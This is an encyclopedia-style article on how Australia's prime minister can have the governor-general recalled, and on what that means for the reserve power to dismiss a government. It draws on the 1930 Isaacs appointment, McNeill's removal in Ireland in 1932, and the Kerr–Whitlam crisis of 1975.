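# Removability of a reserve-power holder by the government it is meant to check

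## Reserve powers, ministerial advice and the governor-general's tenure

A governor-general represents the monarch in a country, such as Australia, Canada or Tuvalu, that shares its monarch with the United Kingdom but governs itself. The governor-general carries out the head of state's functions there, such as appointing ministers, signing bills into law and dissolving parliament so that an election can follow. Ministers nearly always decide how the governor-general uses these powers. In an emergency, though, the governor-general may act alone, and may even remove the prime minister from office (a dismissal). The prime minister can recommend that the monarch end the governor-general's appointment (a recall), and by custom the monarch follows such recommendations. Each can therefore end the other's time in office, which is awkward because part of the governor-general's job is to restrain a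 government that breaks the basic rules.

### Advice, confidence and supply

In a constitutional monarchy the monarch reigns and ministers with seats in parliament govern. The Australian Constitution gives most of the head of state's powers directly to the governor-general, so a governor-general who signs a document is exercising a power of the office and does not need the monarch's approval. According to *Curiously ill-defined*, a Parliament of Australia chapter on the role of the head of state, the prime minister had to get a special act through parliament before Elizabeth II could use even some of these powers on her 1954 tour.

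Ministers control those signatures through advice, meaning their formal recommendations to the monarch or governor-general. Unlike ordinary advice, it normally binds the recipient by convention, an unwritten constitutional rule that office-holders treat as binding though no court enforces it. The men who drafted the Australian Constitution in the 1890s knew these conventions well and deliberately left them out. *Uncertainty and the Exercise of Reserve Powers* (Davidson, 2025) recounts that Edmund Barton, the lead drafter, feared ridicule in London if the bill strayed beyond the law and also valued the flexibility of unwritten rules.

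The convention exists because ministers answer to parliament, and through it to voters, while the governor-general answers to neither. Section 64 of the Constitution requires a new minister to find a seat in parliament within three months. AUSPUBLAW's *The Devil is in the Detail* (2022) treats this requirement as one of the supports of responsible government, the principle that elected representatives must be able to hold those who hold executive power to account.

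Ministerial advice binds the governor-general only while the adviser has a claim to give it. Anne Twomey, in *The Unrecognised Reserve Powers*, a 2012 lecture at the High Court of Australia, attributes that claim to "responsible" ministers, meaning those who hold the confidence of the lower house. A government has that confidence as long as a majority of the house will keep it in office. Prime ministers who have resigned or lost their majority often still make recommendations, but on Twomey's account the governor-general no longer has to follow them. Much of what happens in disputes between the two offices depends on this rule, because a prime minister's power to seek a recall is itself a power to give advice.

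Supply is parliament's authorisation of the money a government needs to keep running, and without it a government soon cannot lawfully pay its staff or bills. A lower house that refuses supply has in effect withdrawn its confidence. In Australia the upper house, the Senate, can also hold up the budget, so a prime minister with a secure majority in the lower house may still run out of money. The Senate held up Gough Whitlam's budget in 1975, and the governor-general, Sir John Kerr, dismissed him. Whitlam remains the only Australian prime minister to have been dismissed.

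### The three classic reserve powers

Reserve powers are the few powers that a head of state may use without, or against, the advice of ministers. Lawyers disagree about how many there are, but most accept three, which Twomey calls the classic ones: appointing a prime minister, refusing to dissolve parliament, and dismissing a prime minister.

The governor-general usually has little choice in appointing a prime minister. Convention requires appointing the person most likely to hold the confidence of the lower house, and after most elections that person is obvious. The choice requires real judgement when nobody has a majority. Australia's 2010 election produced no majority, and Markwell (2015), in *The Office of Governor-General*, thinks the governor-general might have faced difficult choices if the independent and Green members of parliament had not made clear whom they would support.

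Refusing a dissolution means refusing a prime minister's request for an election. A prime minister with a secure majority gets the election almost automatically, even for weak reasons. This is less certain when the prime minister has lost the house or the last election was very recent. In 1950 Sir Alan Lascelles, private secretary to George VI, wrote in a pseudonymous letter to *The Times* that no wise sovereign would refuse a dissolution unless satisfied that the existing parliament could still do its job, that an election would harm the economy, and that another prime minister could govern for a reasonable time with a working majority. In practice the last condition matters most. Twomey writes in *Parliament, the Executive and ViceRegal Reserve Powers* that the prime minister has the governor-general "over a barrel" if no one else can form a government.

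In 1926 Lord Byng, governor-general of Canada, refused an election to Mackenzie King, whose minority government was facing a censure motion. King resigned, and Byng appointed the opposition leader, Arthur Meighen, whose government fell within days. Byng then had to grant Meighen the election he had denied King, and King won it. Australian governors-general refused three such requests in the first decade after the colonies federated in 1901, with much less controversy.

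Dismissal is the most serious of the three powers. A government that the lower house has defeated must either resign or advise a dissolution, and the least disputed ground for dismissal is that it does neither. Twomey makes an exception for a defeat that looks temporary, for example because members missed a vote, and would give the government a reasonable time to win the house back. She also thinks that persistent and serious breaches of the law could justify dismissal, though a governor-general should leave questions of legality to the courts wherever the courts can settle them. In 1975 Australians were divided over whether a governor-general could properly dismiss a government that kept its majority but could not get supply.

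### What an emergency check is for

In her 2018 book *The Veiled Sceptre*, Twomey argues that an unelected official should hold such power because the head of state must be able to uphold the basic principles of the system of government that he or she represents. Davidson quotes her description of the reserve powers as "the last line of defence" against government actions that breach those principles. The phrase implies that parliament, the courts and the voters have already had the chance to act, or cannot act in time.

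The Solomon Islands supplied a clean example in 1994. The prime minister admitted to the governor-general that he no longer had a majority, went on governing, and refused to advise that parliament be summoned. The usual remedy for a government without support is a vote in the house, and the one person whose advice could bring the house together had every reason not to give it. In the end the governor-general dismissed him and summoned parliament, and the Court of Appeal held that the governor-general could issue the summons without advice. (When the same issue arose in 1998 the court decided the other way, which gives some idea of how unsettled the edges of these powers are.)

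On this view, the power to dismiss a government exists for cases where the government controls the means by which it would otherwise be removed. A judge can rule that a minister acted illegally, but Twomey, surveying cases from Nigeria, Fiji and Papua New Guinea, concludes that rulings on who is validly prime minister are usually ineffective against whoever actually holds executive power. A dismissal takes effect at once and sends the dispute back to parliament or the voters.

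Dismissals are very rare, but Twomey suggests that the power may still have an effect between them, because a prime minister who knows it exists may moderate his or her behaviour and so never provoke its use. Davidson takes up the suggestion and adds that nobody knows how far this happens. It would be hard to find out, since prime ministers who back away from an improper course seldom explain why. H. V. Evatt, the Australian judge and politician who wrote the classic study of these powers in 1936, wanted the rules written down partly because their vagueness might lead an over-careful governor-general to fail to act and an over-zealous one to act without good grounds.

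A governor-general might hesitate to use the reserve powers because the rules are uncertain or because they fear being dismissed. In Australia, the origin of that fear can be dated fairly precisely.

### How the prime minister came to control the office

The legal basis of the governor-general's tenure is section 2 of the Australian Constitution, which came into force in 1901. It provides that "A Governor-General appointed by the Queen shall be Her Majesty's representative in the ..." and may exercise there, "during the Queen's pleasure, but subject to this Constitution", the powers that the monarch assigns. "The Queen" means whichever monarch is on the throne. The words "during the Queen's pleasure" create tenure at pleasure, meaning that the appointing authority may end it at any time. The section sets no minimum term, lists no grounds for removal and requires no hearing. It does not mention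 the prime minister, whose role in the governor-general's tenure rests wholly on a convention that has changed without any change to the text.

In 1901 the monarch appointed the governor-general on the advice of ministers in London. The Imperial Conference of 1926, a meeting of the governments of Britain and its self-governing dominions, recalled that at this stage the appointment was made solely on those ministers' advice. The same ministers advised on removal. This colonial arrangement made the governor-general partly an agent of the British government, but it also had the useful effect that an Australian prime minister who wanted to remove a governor-general had to persuade another government. In *Unloading the Duelling Constitutional Six Shooters*, a post on the Australian blog Club Troppo, Ken Parish points out that the prime minister who could have a governor-general removed was then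 a different person from the one the governor-general could dismiss.

The 1926 conference removed the reason for British control. It declared that a governor-general represented the Crown alone, held the same position in a dominion as the King did in Britain, and was not the agent of any British department. It did not recommend how governors-general should be chosen. James Scullin, the Australian prime minister, forced a decision on this in March 1930, when his cabinet nominated Sir Isaac Isaacs, a High Court judge born in Melbourne. Every previous governor-general of Australia had come from Britain. George V's private secretary described the King as "horrified".

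Eight months of resistance followed, which John Waugh's *An Australian in the Palace of the King–Emperor* reconstructs from the royal and government archives. Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, at first disputed Scullin's right to advise the King, objected that Isaacs was too old at 75, and persuaded Scullin to wait for the next conference. By then South Africa and the Irish Free State were making the same claim as Australia, and MacDonald gave way. The Imperial Conference of 1930 recorded that only the King and the dominion concerned had an interest in an appointment, and that the King would act on the advice of the dominion's own responsible ministers, who would consult him informally before tendering formal advice.

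All six statements the conference adopted on this subject concern appointment, and none deals with removal. Hugh Macmillan, a newly appointed judicial member of the House of Lords whom the Palace consulted privately that November, thought it inappropriate that the ministry of the day could secure its own nominee, especially as the power to advise on appointment "must presumably carry with it the power also to advise as to removal". He nevertheless told the King to accept Isaacs.

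The removal power did not simply pass to the monarch as a neutral party, because a minister had to answer for the appointment and the King could not. British ministers had renounced any say, which left only Scullin. If the King refused his advice, Scullin could resign and fight an election on the refusal, and if he won, the Crown would suffer what Macmillan called "considerable humiliation". A monarch who personally chose or protected a governor-general would have to take sides in Australian politics. On 29 November 1930 George V argued with Scullin for about 45 minutes and then, according to Scullin's record, conceded: "being a constitutional monarch I must, Mr Scullin, accept your advice". Isaacs took up the post in January 1931.

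The older system, in which British ministers advised on appointments, survived for the governors of the Australian states. The Taranaki Daily News reported in *Imperial Appointments* (1930) that J. H. Thomas, the British minister for the dominions, had said in December 1930 that the conference's conclusions did not apply to them. In February 1968 the premier of South Australia, Don Dunstan, recommended a new governor only days before a state election. Ministers in London held the appointment back until after the vote, and Dunstan's successor then chose someone else. State premiers gained the right to advise the Queen directly only with the Australia Acts of 1986. At the national level, no outside government had advised on the appointment of the governor-general since 1930.

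Isaacs seems to have seen the danger at once. He was chief justice when he was appointed, with tenure for life and a judicial salary. As governor-general he would have neither, and George V had already remarked to Scullin that after a change of government a new prime minister might want a new governor-general. Isaacs extracted a letter from Scullin, which Waugh describes as "purporting to guarantee" the usual five-year term, so that he could do the job "without fear or favor". Waugh notes that the letter also protected his finances. In it, Scullin wrote that his government would regard contrary advice from any Australian government as inconsistent with their understanding. Scullin was promising how other governments would behave, and no court would have enforced the promise. He lost the election of December 1931, but his successors left Isaacs in place until 1936, so the letter was never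 tested.

The law has not changed since. Markwell writes that there is strictly no term of office, only a practice of treating the appointment as lasting about five years, which governments can extend when it suits them. Dame Quentin Bryce, governor-general from 2008, stayed a little over six months longer to remain in office through an election. The practice gives a governor-general no right to serve the full five years if the prime minister advises otherwise. Since 1930, therefore, the person who might have to dismiss an Australian prime minister has held office on that prime minister's advice.

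## How a governor-general is recalled, step by step

No statute sets out how to recall a governor-general of Australia. The power comes from section 2 of the Constitution, and most of the procedure is convention. Several points remain unsettled because no Australian prime minister has completed a recall. The best evidence on them comes from the Irish Free State, whose government forced out its governor-general in 1932, and from a smaller Australian removal in October 1975.

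### From the prime minister's decision to the monarch's signature

A recall begins with the prime minister's decision, which the law barely constrains. Elizabeth II signed the current Letters Patent, the formal document in which the monarch sets the terms of the office, in 2008. *Letters Patent Relating to the Office of Governor-General* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2019) mentions removal only to settle who acts afterwards. The prime minister needs no stated cause, parliamentary vote or cabinet approval, though some other countries require cause or a vote. By convention the decision belongs to the prime minister, an extension of the rule on appointments that the Imperial Conference adopted in 1930.

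The prime minister must then advise the monarch to end the appointment. The Letters Patent require a commission, a document bearing the monarch's own signature and the Great Seal of Australia, to appoint a governor-general, but they prescribe no form for a request to remove one. After 1975 many Australians supposed that a telephone call to Buckingham Palace would be enough. An advisory committee to the Constitutional Commission, which the federal government set up in the 1980s, doubted this. *The Role of a State Governor*, a lecture of about 1988 on the website of Australians for Constitutional Monarchy, reports that the committee thought it highly improbable that the Queen would act without taking time to consult, and perhaps asking for the advice in writing. A telephone call could probably start a recall, but it is not known whether a call alone would be enough.

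The advice passes through the monarch's private secretary, who has no constitutional authority but a good deal of influence over timing. He can raise legal difficulties and report the monarch's likely reaction before the prime minister gives formal advice. He also corresponds with the governor-general. In July 1932 Sir Clive Wigram, private secretary to George V, wrote a sympathetic letter to James McNeill, the Irish governor-general, and assured him that it would not circulate in Downing Street (UCD Cultural Heritage Collections, *A considered policy*, 2025). No written rule covers whether the private secretary should warn a governor-general that the monarch has been advised to recall them.

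The monarch, who acts next, has the right to be consulted, to encourage and to warn, according to the Victorian constitutional writer Walter Bagehot. In a recall, that would let the monarch ask for reasons, suggest waiting, or press for a quieter resolution. The monarch could legally refuse the advice, since the appointment lasts during the monarch's pleasure and no court would order the monarch to end it, but convention almost certainly forbids refusal. The advisory committee wrote of the Queen's "ultimate duty to act on that advice", and Charteris (1975), in *Letter from the Palace*, told Kerr much the same on her behalf five weeks before Kerr dismissed Whitlam.

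No rule fixes how long the monarch may take to act on advice to recall a governor-general. It is also uncertain what the monarch should do if the prime minister giving that advice has lost the confidence of the lower house. In Twomey's view, a governor-general need not follow advice from such a prime minister. If the same reasoning applies to the monarch, the monarch could refuse a recall when the governor-general has the clearest ground for dismissing the prime minister, but no case has tested this.

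Finally, the monarch must act to end the appointment. Samantha Mostyn's commission (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) appoints her "during Our pleasure" but does not specify how that pleasure ends. The Letters Patent require the government to publish commissions of appointment in the official gazette, but they have no matching rule for terminations. A recall might therefore take effect when the monarch signs, when the governor-general hears of it, or when the government announces it. The timing matters because the governor-general keeps every power of the office until the recall takes effect.

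One administrative precedent favours the first answer. In 1972 British officials ended a standing commission for the commander of British forces in Hong Kong. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Dormant Commission* (1972) shows that they treated it as terminated once the Queen had approved, and planned to tell the governor and retrieve the original from the commander only after that.

The advisory committee pointed to a better rule in Queensland, where a governor's appointment ends only when the state government's gazette publishes a document signed by the monarch. It thought a similar clause for the governor-general would correct the belief that the Queen had to act as soon as she received advice, while leaving the prime minister's power intact. The Letters Patent of 2008 contain no such clause.

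### Who holds the powers in the vacancy

Section 4 of the Constitution lets the monarch appoint someone to administer the government when there is no governor-general. Many dominions gave this job to the chief justice. Australia did not, because the framers of its Constitution did not want him to have it (Keith, *Responsible Government in the Dominions*). Australia relies instead on dormant commissions, which are standing appointments to act as governor-general when the office is vacant or its holder absent. State governors usually hold them, though in 2023 Charles III gave one to Sir Peter Cosgrove, a retired governor-general (Federal Register of Legislation, 2023). The commission for Paul de Jersey, then governor of Queensland, lists the governor-general's "removal" among the events that bring it into operation (Federal Register of Legislation, 2014).

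An administrator standing in for the governor-general receives all the governor-general's powers, so in principle the administrator could dismiss the prime minister who had just removed the governor-general. The Letters Patent make this unlikely. After a removal, the administrator may take over only at the prime minister's request, so a prime minister who has secured a recall decides when the administrator starts work. If the prime minister is dead, incapacitated or abroad, the deputy prime minister or the next most senior available minister makes the request. The administrator must also have sworn the oaths of allegiance and office before a High Court judge.

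The prime minister can also change who is on standby, because the monarch can revoke dormant commissions at any time. The prime minister can even ask the monarch to rewrite the Letters Patent. The main limit is practical, because a government needs someone to sign its bills and a vacancy soon becomes a nuisance, as Éamon de Valera's government found in Ireland.

### Ireland, 1932: removing McNeill

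The Irish Free State had been a self-governing dominion since 1922. Its prime minister was called the president of the Executive Council, and de Valera took office after the 1932 election. He wanted to abolish the governor-generalship, which many Irish people saw as a remnant of British rule. In April two of his ministers walked out of a reception at the French legation in Dublin when McNeill arrived. In June the government asked McNeill not to welcome visitors to a Catholic congress in his official capacity. McNeill demanded an apology, received none, and published the correspondence although de Valera had formally asked him not to. On 7 July he had written to de Valera, "I know that you can have me removed". De Valera sought his resignation. McNeill told Wigram that resigning might save him trouble but would not be the more honourable way to serve the King.

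De Valera then had to use the formal procedure. The *Handwritten memorandum from John J. Hearne to Joseph P. Walshe* (1932) accompanied a draft submission to the King, which the legal adviser at the Department of External Affairs sent to the department's secretary on 5 September. Hearne thought the draft's first paragraph, which advised the King to end the appointment, was enough by itself. But the government did not mean to name a successor yet, so he wanted to tell the King what would happen in the interval. He classed the termination as a "removal" under the Irish Letters Patent of 1922, which had a rule for vacancies. The chief justice would take over automatically, but only if he met the Letters Patent's conditions, a caveat that turned out to be the important part of the memorandum.

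The submission is dated 9 September, and UCD Cultural Heritage Collections lists memoranda from Wigram about it from 14 September onwards. On 20 September John Dulanty, the Irish high commissioner in London, saw George V, who did not refuse but asked him to tell McNeill, as a message from the King, that the best course was to resign. Walshe reported this in a *Telegram from Joseph P. Walshe to Seán Murphy* (1932) and was pleased that it kept British officials out of the procedure. On 29 September Walshe described McNeill as "still adamant against resigning" but likely to give way if the King asked him in person. The King was too busy to see McNeill before the following Monday.

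On that Monday, 3 October, McNeill had a long audience at Buckingham Palace and stayed to lunch with the King and Queen, according to the Feilding Star's *Free State Sensation* (1932). Dulanty's office then announced that the King, on the president's advice, "has approved of Mr. James McNeill relinquishing the office", as quoted in the Rotorua Morning Post's *Official Statement* (1932). "Relinquishing" was a compromise, which Walshe called an "implied undertaking with the King and the Governor General" in his *Memorandum by Joseph P. Walshe for Seán T. O'Ceallaigh* (1932). He was furious with *The Irish Press*, the newspaper de Valera controlled, for using the word "dismissal" on the day of the audience. He thought that if the word had reached London in time, McNeill might have become "completely intractable" and set off a crisis ending in an election, a republic, or both. In the same memorandum,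 he congratulated the government on having "achieved our purpose of removing him".

The announcement came 24 days after the date on the submission, and McNeill left at the end of October, three months before his term was due to end. The King had evidently used his right to be consulted to protect McNeill's dignity and made no attempt to save his job. Meanwhile, McNeill knew he would be removed and still held all his powers. He had no reason to use them against de Valera, who had a majority in the Dáil, the lower house, and had broken no constitutional rule that would justify dismissal. In a real emergency, a governor-general would have had the same weeks to act.

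### Ireland, 1932: filling the gap

The government had more trouble with the vacancy than with the removal. The announcement on 3 October had promised that three judges, including the chief justice, would temporarily do the governor-general's work. On 18 October Walshe found no basis for this in the rules. Under the Letters Patent, only the chief justice could act while he was available, and only after swearing an oath of allegiance to the King and an oath of office. In his *Memorandum from Joseph P. Walshe to Eamon de Valera* (1932), Walshe warned of a constitutional "hiatus" from 1 November. He saw no way to avoid it because he thought the King could hardly accept advice to change the procedure that made a named person his representative.

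The chief justice, Hugh Kennedy, would not take the oaths. The government argued that the powers passed to him automatically when the office fell vacant, with no formality needed. Kennedy disagreed. According to the *Letter from Joseph P. Walshe to John W. Dulanty* (1932), he held that the King could not compel anyone in the Irish Free State to act as his deputy and that no Irish statute obliged a chief justice to do so. He offered to act on a warrant from the King, issued on the Irish government's advice, without taking any oath. The officials saw that anyone could then challenge what he signed on the ground that he had not met the conditions in the Letters Patent.

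British ministers had no formal part in this process. When their officials passed on an opinion, Walshe replied in his *Letter from Joseph P. Walshe to Sir Harry Batterbee* (1932) that the King acted "exclusively on the advice of the Government of the Commonwealth concerned", citing the 1930 conference report. But the King was also king of the United Kingdom, and de Valera's government was in open dispute with London about the oath. On 14 November Wigram told Dulanty that the King could not ignore the dispute, and that it seemed impossible for him to act until the two governments had settled it.

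The day before, Walshe had sent London a new proposal from Dublin. The speaker of the Dáil, the chairman of the upper house and de Valera, the president of the Executive Council, would hold the governor-general's powers as a commission. This would have given de Valera, as head of government, a share in the power to dismiss himself. Wigram objected that the Treaty with Britain and the Irish constitution barred the president from acting as governor-general, and he doubted that the president could sit on the commission either. He compared his doing so to a judge sitting on a jury, according to the *Letter from John W. Dulanty to Joseph P. Walshe* (1932).

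On 19 November the Department of External Affairs (1932) prepared a message telling the King that informal consultation had failed and that the government would feel obliged to advise him formally to issue the warrant to Kennedy, or to appoint the commission if he preferred. Formal advice would have forced the King to accept or refuse, but three days later the ministers gave up on Kennedy. The *Telegram from Seán T. O'Ceallaigh to Eamon de Valera* (1932) proposed Domhnall Ua Buachalla, also known as Donal Buckley, and suggested vesting the powers in him personally to avoid continuing the office. Archontology's *Irish Free State* attributes the retreat to bills that were waiting for royal assent. In the end the King appointed Ua Buachalla governor-general in the ordinary way. Ua Buachalla took the oaths on 26 November at his brother's house near Dublin, after a vacancy of 25 days. Kennedy,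 who had refused to take them himself, administered them, as the Kildare Observer's *Governor General* (1932) reported.

The Irish case is therefore good evidence that a monarch will not protect a governor-general from recall. It is weaker evidence about whether a monarch would refuse a government's other requests, because the Palace blocked de Valera's plans for the vacancy for most of November, though only while they were still informal proposals.

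### Sir Colin Hannah's dormant commission, October 1975

In the Australian case, Sir Colin Hannah was governor of Queensland and also held a dormant commission, a standby appointment to act as governor-general. On 15 October 1975 he gave a speech calling the Whitlam government "fumbling" and inept, which broke the convention that the monarch's representatives stay out of politics. *Palindromic Pro-Consul Speaks Out* (1975) notes that Malcolm Fraser, the leader of the opposition, announced on the same day that his side would block the budget in the Senate. Whitlam decided to advise the Queen to end Hannah's dormant commission. According to an account in The Conversation of the correspondence between Kerr and the Palace, both his own department and the Attorney-General's Department advised him against it, but he went ahead.

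According to the National Archives of Australia's list of *The Governor-General's periodic confidential reports to the Queen*, Kerr told the Palace on 20 October that Whitlam intended to have the commission withdrawn. Charteris discussed the matter in a letter on 23 October. Whitlam announced the revocation in a press release, *Sir Colin Hannah* (1975), on 26 October, eleven days after the speech, and Charteris confirmed it to Kerr the next day. The date of Whitlam's formal advice is uncertain, but if he had not yet sent it when Kerr wrote on 20 October, the Queen took at most six days to act on it.

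This was much quicker than the removal of McNeill, partly because Hannah lost only a contingent right to stand in for Kerr and went on governing Queensland. Other state governors could stand in instead, so the revocation left no vacancy. There was also less to negotiate, since Whitlam wanted a public rebuke and the Irish officials had wanted to avoid one. Neither monarch refused the advice. The Hannah affair gave Kerr evidence that Whitlam would advise a removal even over a few rude remarks, and that the Palace would comply within days.

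### State governors before and after 1986

Whitlam could not remove Hannah from the governorship. The Queensland opposition petitioned the Queen to do so, but British ministers still advised her on appointing and removing state governors, and a state government had to approach them through the Foreign and Commonwealth Office in London. Hannah therefore held two posts at the pleasure of the Queen, who took advice about them from two governments. Two years earlier, when the idea arose of letting state premiers approach the Queen directly, Charteris (1973), in *Letter Charteris to Bunting*, had warned against any situation in which she could receive conflicting advice from two ministers.

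The British link gave state governors some of the protection that governors-general had lost in 1930. A lecturer in about 1988 thought that the British government had in practice deferred to the states' wishes since the Second World War, but the delay to Dunstan's nominee in 1968 shows that it could still hold up an appointment.

The Australia Acts of 1986 ended this. Under the *Australia Act 1986*, on the Federal Register of Legislation, the governor exercises nearly all the monarch's powers in a state, but the monarch keeps the power to appoint and dismiss governors. State premiers gained roughly the power that prime ministers had held since 1930. Their legal footing is firmer because a statute makes the premier the adviser on a governor's removal, while the prime minister's role as adviser on a governor-general's removal rests only on convention. In both cases, the monarch's duty to follow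 the advice is a matter of convention.

Queensland added its requirement for a signed and published document in 1986 and put it into a state act the following year. The lecturer concluded that this appeared to rule out instantly removing a governor to stop him doing his constitutional duty. That is probably right, though most of the protection comes from having to wait for a signature in London, since the state government publishes the gazette itself and could do so quickly. Queensland also requires a referendum before anyone can abolish or alter the office of governor, but this doesn't protect the person holding it from removal.

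### Why dismissal is faster

A governor-general needs no one else's signature to dismiss a prime minister. Under section 64 of the Constitution, ministers hold office during the governor-general's pleasure, so a prime minister's tenure is no more secure than a governor-general's. According to the *Vice-Regal notice* (1975) that Government House issued to the newspapers, on 11 November 1975 Kerr attended a Remembrance Day ceremony in the morning, then received Whitlam and ended his commission, and then swore in Fraser. That afternoon he received Fraser as prime minister. He informed the Palace after the dismissal.

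Dismissal also ends a prime minister's right to advise the monarch, including on the governor-general's recall. When Whitlam telephoned Charteris later on the day Kerr dismissed him, he said he was speaking as a "private citizen", according to the Australian Monarchist League's *Letter From The Palace*, and he did not ask Charteris to approach the Queen. A governor-general whose recall has been requested, by contrast, can still dismiss the prime minister while the monarch considers the advice.

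It is hard to judge how large this advantage would be if the prime minister were in a hurry, because De Valera had no deadline and Hannah's commission was a side issue in a larger crisis. A prime minister who expected to be dismissed that afternoon would press for an answer within hours, and a monarch who accepted that the advice was binding might give one. But even one day of consultation would leave the governor-general time to act.

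## Kerr, Whitlam and the fear of recall in 1975

Kerr could dismiss Whitlam with his own signature, while Whitlam could remove Kerr only by advising the Queen. From September 1975 until the day he dismissed Whitlam, Kerr still worried about being recalled, and he later gave this as his reason for not warning Whitlam. Historians can now follow that worry closely in the 212 letters between Kerr and the Palace that the National Archives of Australia released in 2020, after Jenny Hocking, Whitlam's biographer, sued for access and won in the High Court.

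### The deadlock over supply

Whitlam's Labor government had a majority in the House of Representatives, but Fraser's opposition controlled the Senate by one seat. From 16 October the Senate deferred the budget three times to force an early election for the House. Whitlam refused to call one and preferred an election for half the Senate, which was due anyway. According to the historian Chris Wallace in The Conversation, he told Kerr that if this failed he would send both houses to an election in February 1976. Kerr (1975), in *Letter from Sir John Kerr*, expected the government to be able to pay most public servants until the end of November. After that it planned to issue certificates, which it hoped the banks would accept as security for loans. Kerr told the Palace that the scheme was messy and would leave many of the government's needs uncovered. Any election before Christmas had to be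 called by 11 November, which Kerr described as "the last day for action".

### What Kerr told Prince Charles

In mid-September, before the Senate had blocked supply, Kerr, Whitlam and Prince Charles were in Port Moresby for Papua New Guinea's independence celebrations. Whitlam himself suggested that Kerr might dismiss him at the height of a crisis, and argued that Fraser would then have trouble getting supply too. Kerr reported this to Sir Martin Charteris, the Queen's private secretary, on 20 September (*Letter by Sir John Kerr*, 1975). He added that if only an election could end a deadlock and Whitlam would not advise one, "I may have to find someone who will". He described the talk as friendly and said his mind was open.

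Kerr did not mention recall in that letter, but he had already discussed it with Charles. *The Palace letters case* (Hocking, 2021) dates their conversation to 15 September. Kerr described what they said in a private journal he wrote in 1980. He recalled telling Charles that he was considering having to dismiss the government, and that Whitlam might try to remove him if he heard of it. By his account, Charles replied, "surely the Queen should not have to accept advice that you should be recalled" at such a moment.

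Hocking (2017), in *Why was Malcolm Fraser Hidden at Yarralumla*, calls this exchange "clearly improper at the highest level". (Yarralumla is the governor-general's house in Canberra.) Charles was 26 and had no constitutional role in Australia, so nothing he said could bind the Queen, but he could carry a message. David Solomon, one of Whitlam's press secretaries in 1975, argues that Kerr intended him to in *The Palace Letters show that the Palace effectively encouraged John Kerr* (2020), published in the Australian online journal Pearls and Irritations. Whether or not Kerr planned it, his fear of recall reached the Palace by word of mouth, without Whitlam's knowledge.

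### Charteris's answer

Charles reported the conversation to the Queen, and on 2 October Charteris wrote to Kerr. He understood that Whitlam might advise the Queen to end Kerr's commission, presumably to replace him with somebody "more amenable to his wishes". If that happened, Charteris wrote, "you may be sure that The Queen would take most unkindly to it", and there would be "considerable comings and goings". But she was a constitutional sovereign, he added, and would in the end have "no option" but to follow her prime minister's advice. He hoped it would never come to this, and suggested that the more one thinks about such things, the less likely they are to happen.

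Kerr's journal gives a more encouraging account. In a passage quoted by Hocking (2017), he records that Charteris wrote to him about this "contingency" and said that the Palace could "try to delay things". In *‘I never had any doubts about the Palace’s attitude’* (2019), Hocking dates the message to early October and concludes that the Queen had agreed to protect Kerr's position. Both articles appeared before the letters were opened.

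Kerr was almost certainly describing the letter of 2 October. The date and subject match, and Hocking reports that Charteris sent the message in writing. The National Archives of Australia's summary of the correspondence lists no other letter from the Palace about recalling Kerr in the weeks before the dismissal. Kerr's journal even includes the unwelcome part of the message. According to The Conversation's *Archive records shed new light on UK role in Whitlam’s dismissal*, Kerr recorded that he, Charles and Charteris all accepted that the Queen "would have to take the prime minister's advice".

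The two versions still differ on what would happen before she took it. Charteris predicted a fuss, whereas Kerr remembered an offer to stall. Kerr may have remembered the phrase as more favourable to him than it was, since by 1980 he had spent five years defending himself. Charteris may also have gone further by telephone. The two men sometimes spoke by telephone, and in a letter of 5 December Kerr thanked Charteris for a call about Kerr's possible resignation, according to the National Archives of Australia. But the archives' summary gives no sign of such a call in October.

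Sir William Heseltine, the Queen's assistant private secretary in 1975, has supported the stronger version. Hocking reports in her 2019 article that he acknowledged decades later that the Queen would not have acted on advice to recall Kerr and would have followed a "policy of political delay". This is good evidence that the Palace would have moved slowly, but much weaker evidence that anyone promised Kerr this at the time, because Heseltine was describing what the Queen would have done rather than what Charteris had told Kerr.

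Delay would have helped Kerr even if the Queen eventually gave way, because he could have dismissed Whitlam while she deliberated. A reading of the letters published on OxPol, the blog of Oxford University's politics department, falls between those of the Palace's critics and its defenders. On this reading, the final part of Charteris's message was clear, but "comings and goings" offered some hope of delay. Kerr could reasonably conclude from the letter that he would lose his office if Whitlam insisted, though probably not within hours.

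### "A race to the Palace"

Whitlam talked openly about the same possibility. Kerr told the Palace that at an official dinner Whitlam had said it might be a question of "whether I get to the Queen first for your recall" or whether Kerr got in first with the dismissal. "We all laughed," Kerr added. Bay Post's *Quotes from the Palace Letters* dates his letter to 17 October. (The Canberra Times places the dinner in late October, which cannot be right if Kerr had already written about it on the 17th.)

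In *Letter from Sir John Kerr dated 20th November 1975*, Kerr (1975) reported that Whitlam had said several times that the crisis could end in "a race to the Palace". Whitlam sometimes said it jokingly, but always, Kerr thought, with "underlying seriousness". Kerr saw that the image was wrong, because "only he [Whitlam] had to go to the Palace". He was sure that Whitlam knew this too, and concluded that the talk of a race was really a threat. He did not correct Whitlam.

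Whitlam maintained afterwards that the dinner remark was flippant, and a good deal of evidence supports him. He made it in company, and according to the archives' summary of Kerr's letter of 17 October, the two men were still on friendly terms. A prime minister who seriously planned a recall would also have had good reason to keep it secret. Whitlam does not seem to have expected a dismissal, which would have been his main reason to have Kerr recalled first. Kerr had "no doubt" that Whitlam believed Kerr would not dismiss him. Solomon cites a passage in Kerr's memoirs in which Whitlam tells Kerr, some months before the dismissal, that Kerr would never have become prime minister because he was "not ruthless enough".

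Other writers take the threat more seriously. Anne Twomey, also in The Conversation, accepts that Kerr heard menace in the jokes, and adds that after Whitlam had advised the removal of Hannah's dormant commission over a speech, Kerr knew Whitlam would not hesitate to seek his recall. Wallace goes further and writes that Whitlam "candidly" told Kerr he would ask the Queen to replace him if he obstructed the government's election plan. If that is right, Whitlam stated his intention openly and Kerr did not have to infer it from a joke. But Kerr did not describe such a statement in his letter of 20 November, where it would have helped his case. He referred only to the race, which he called "one other statement" that Whitlam had made.

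Whitlam may well have been joking about a recall that he would also have sought. Kerr had heard Whitlam, the only person who could bring it about, mention the possibility several times, and the Palace had told Kerr in writing that the Queen would eventually comply. Michelle Grattan, a political journalist who covered the crisis, called Kerr's fear "probably reasonably-based", which seems fair.

### Mason's advice to warn

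Sir Anthony Mason, a High Court judge whom Kerr consulted in secret, nevertheless advised him to warn Whitlam. Mason also drafted a letter of dismissal for Kerr. Kerr's papers include a 14-page typed account of what he called a "rolling conversation" with Mason over several months of 1975. He credited this conversation with "fortifying me for the action I was to take". In *Anthony Mason's legacy* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026), Hocking describes her shock at finding the account, which she published in 2012.

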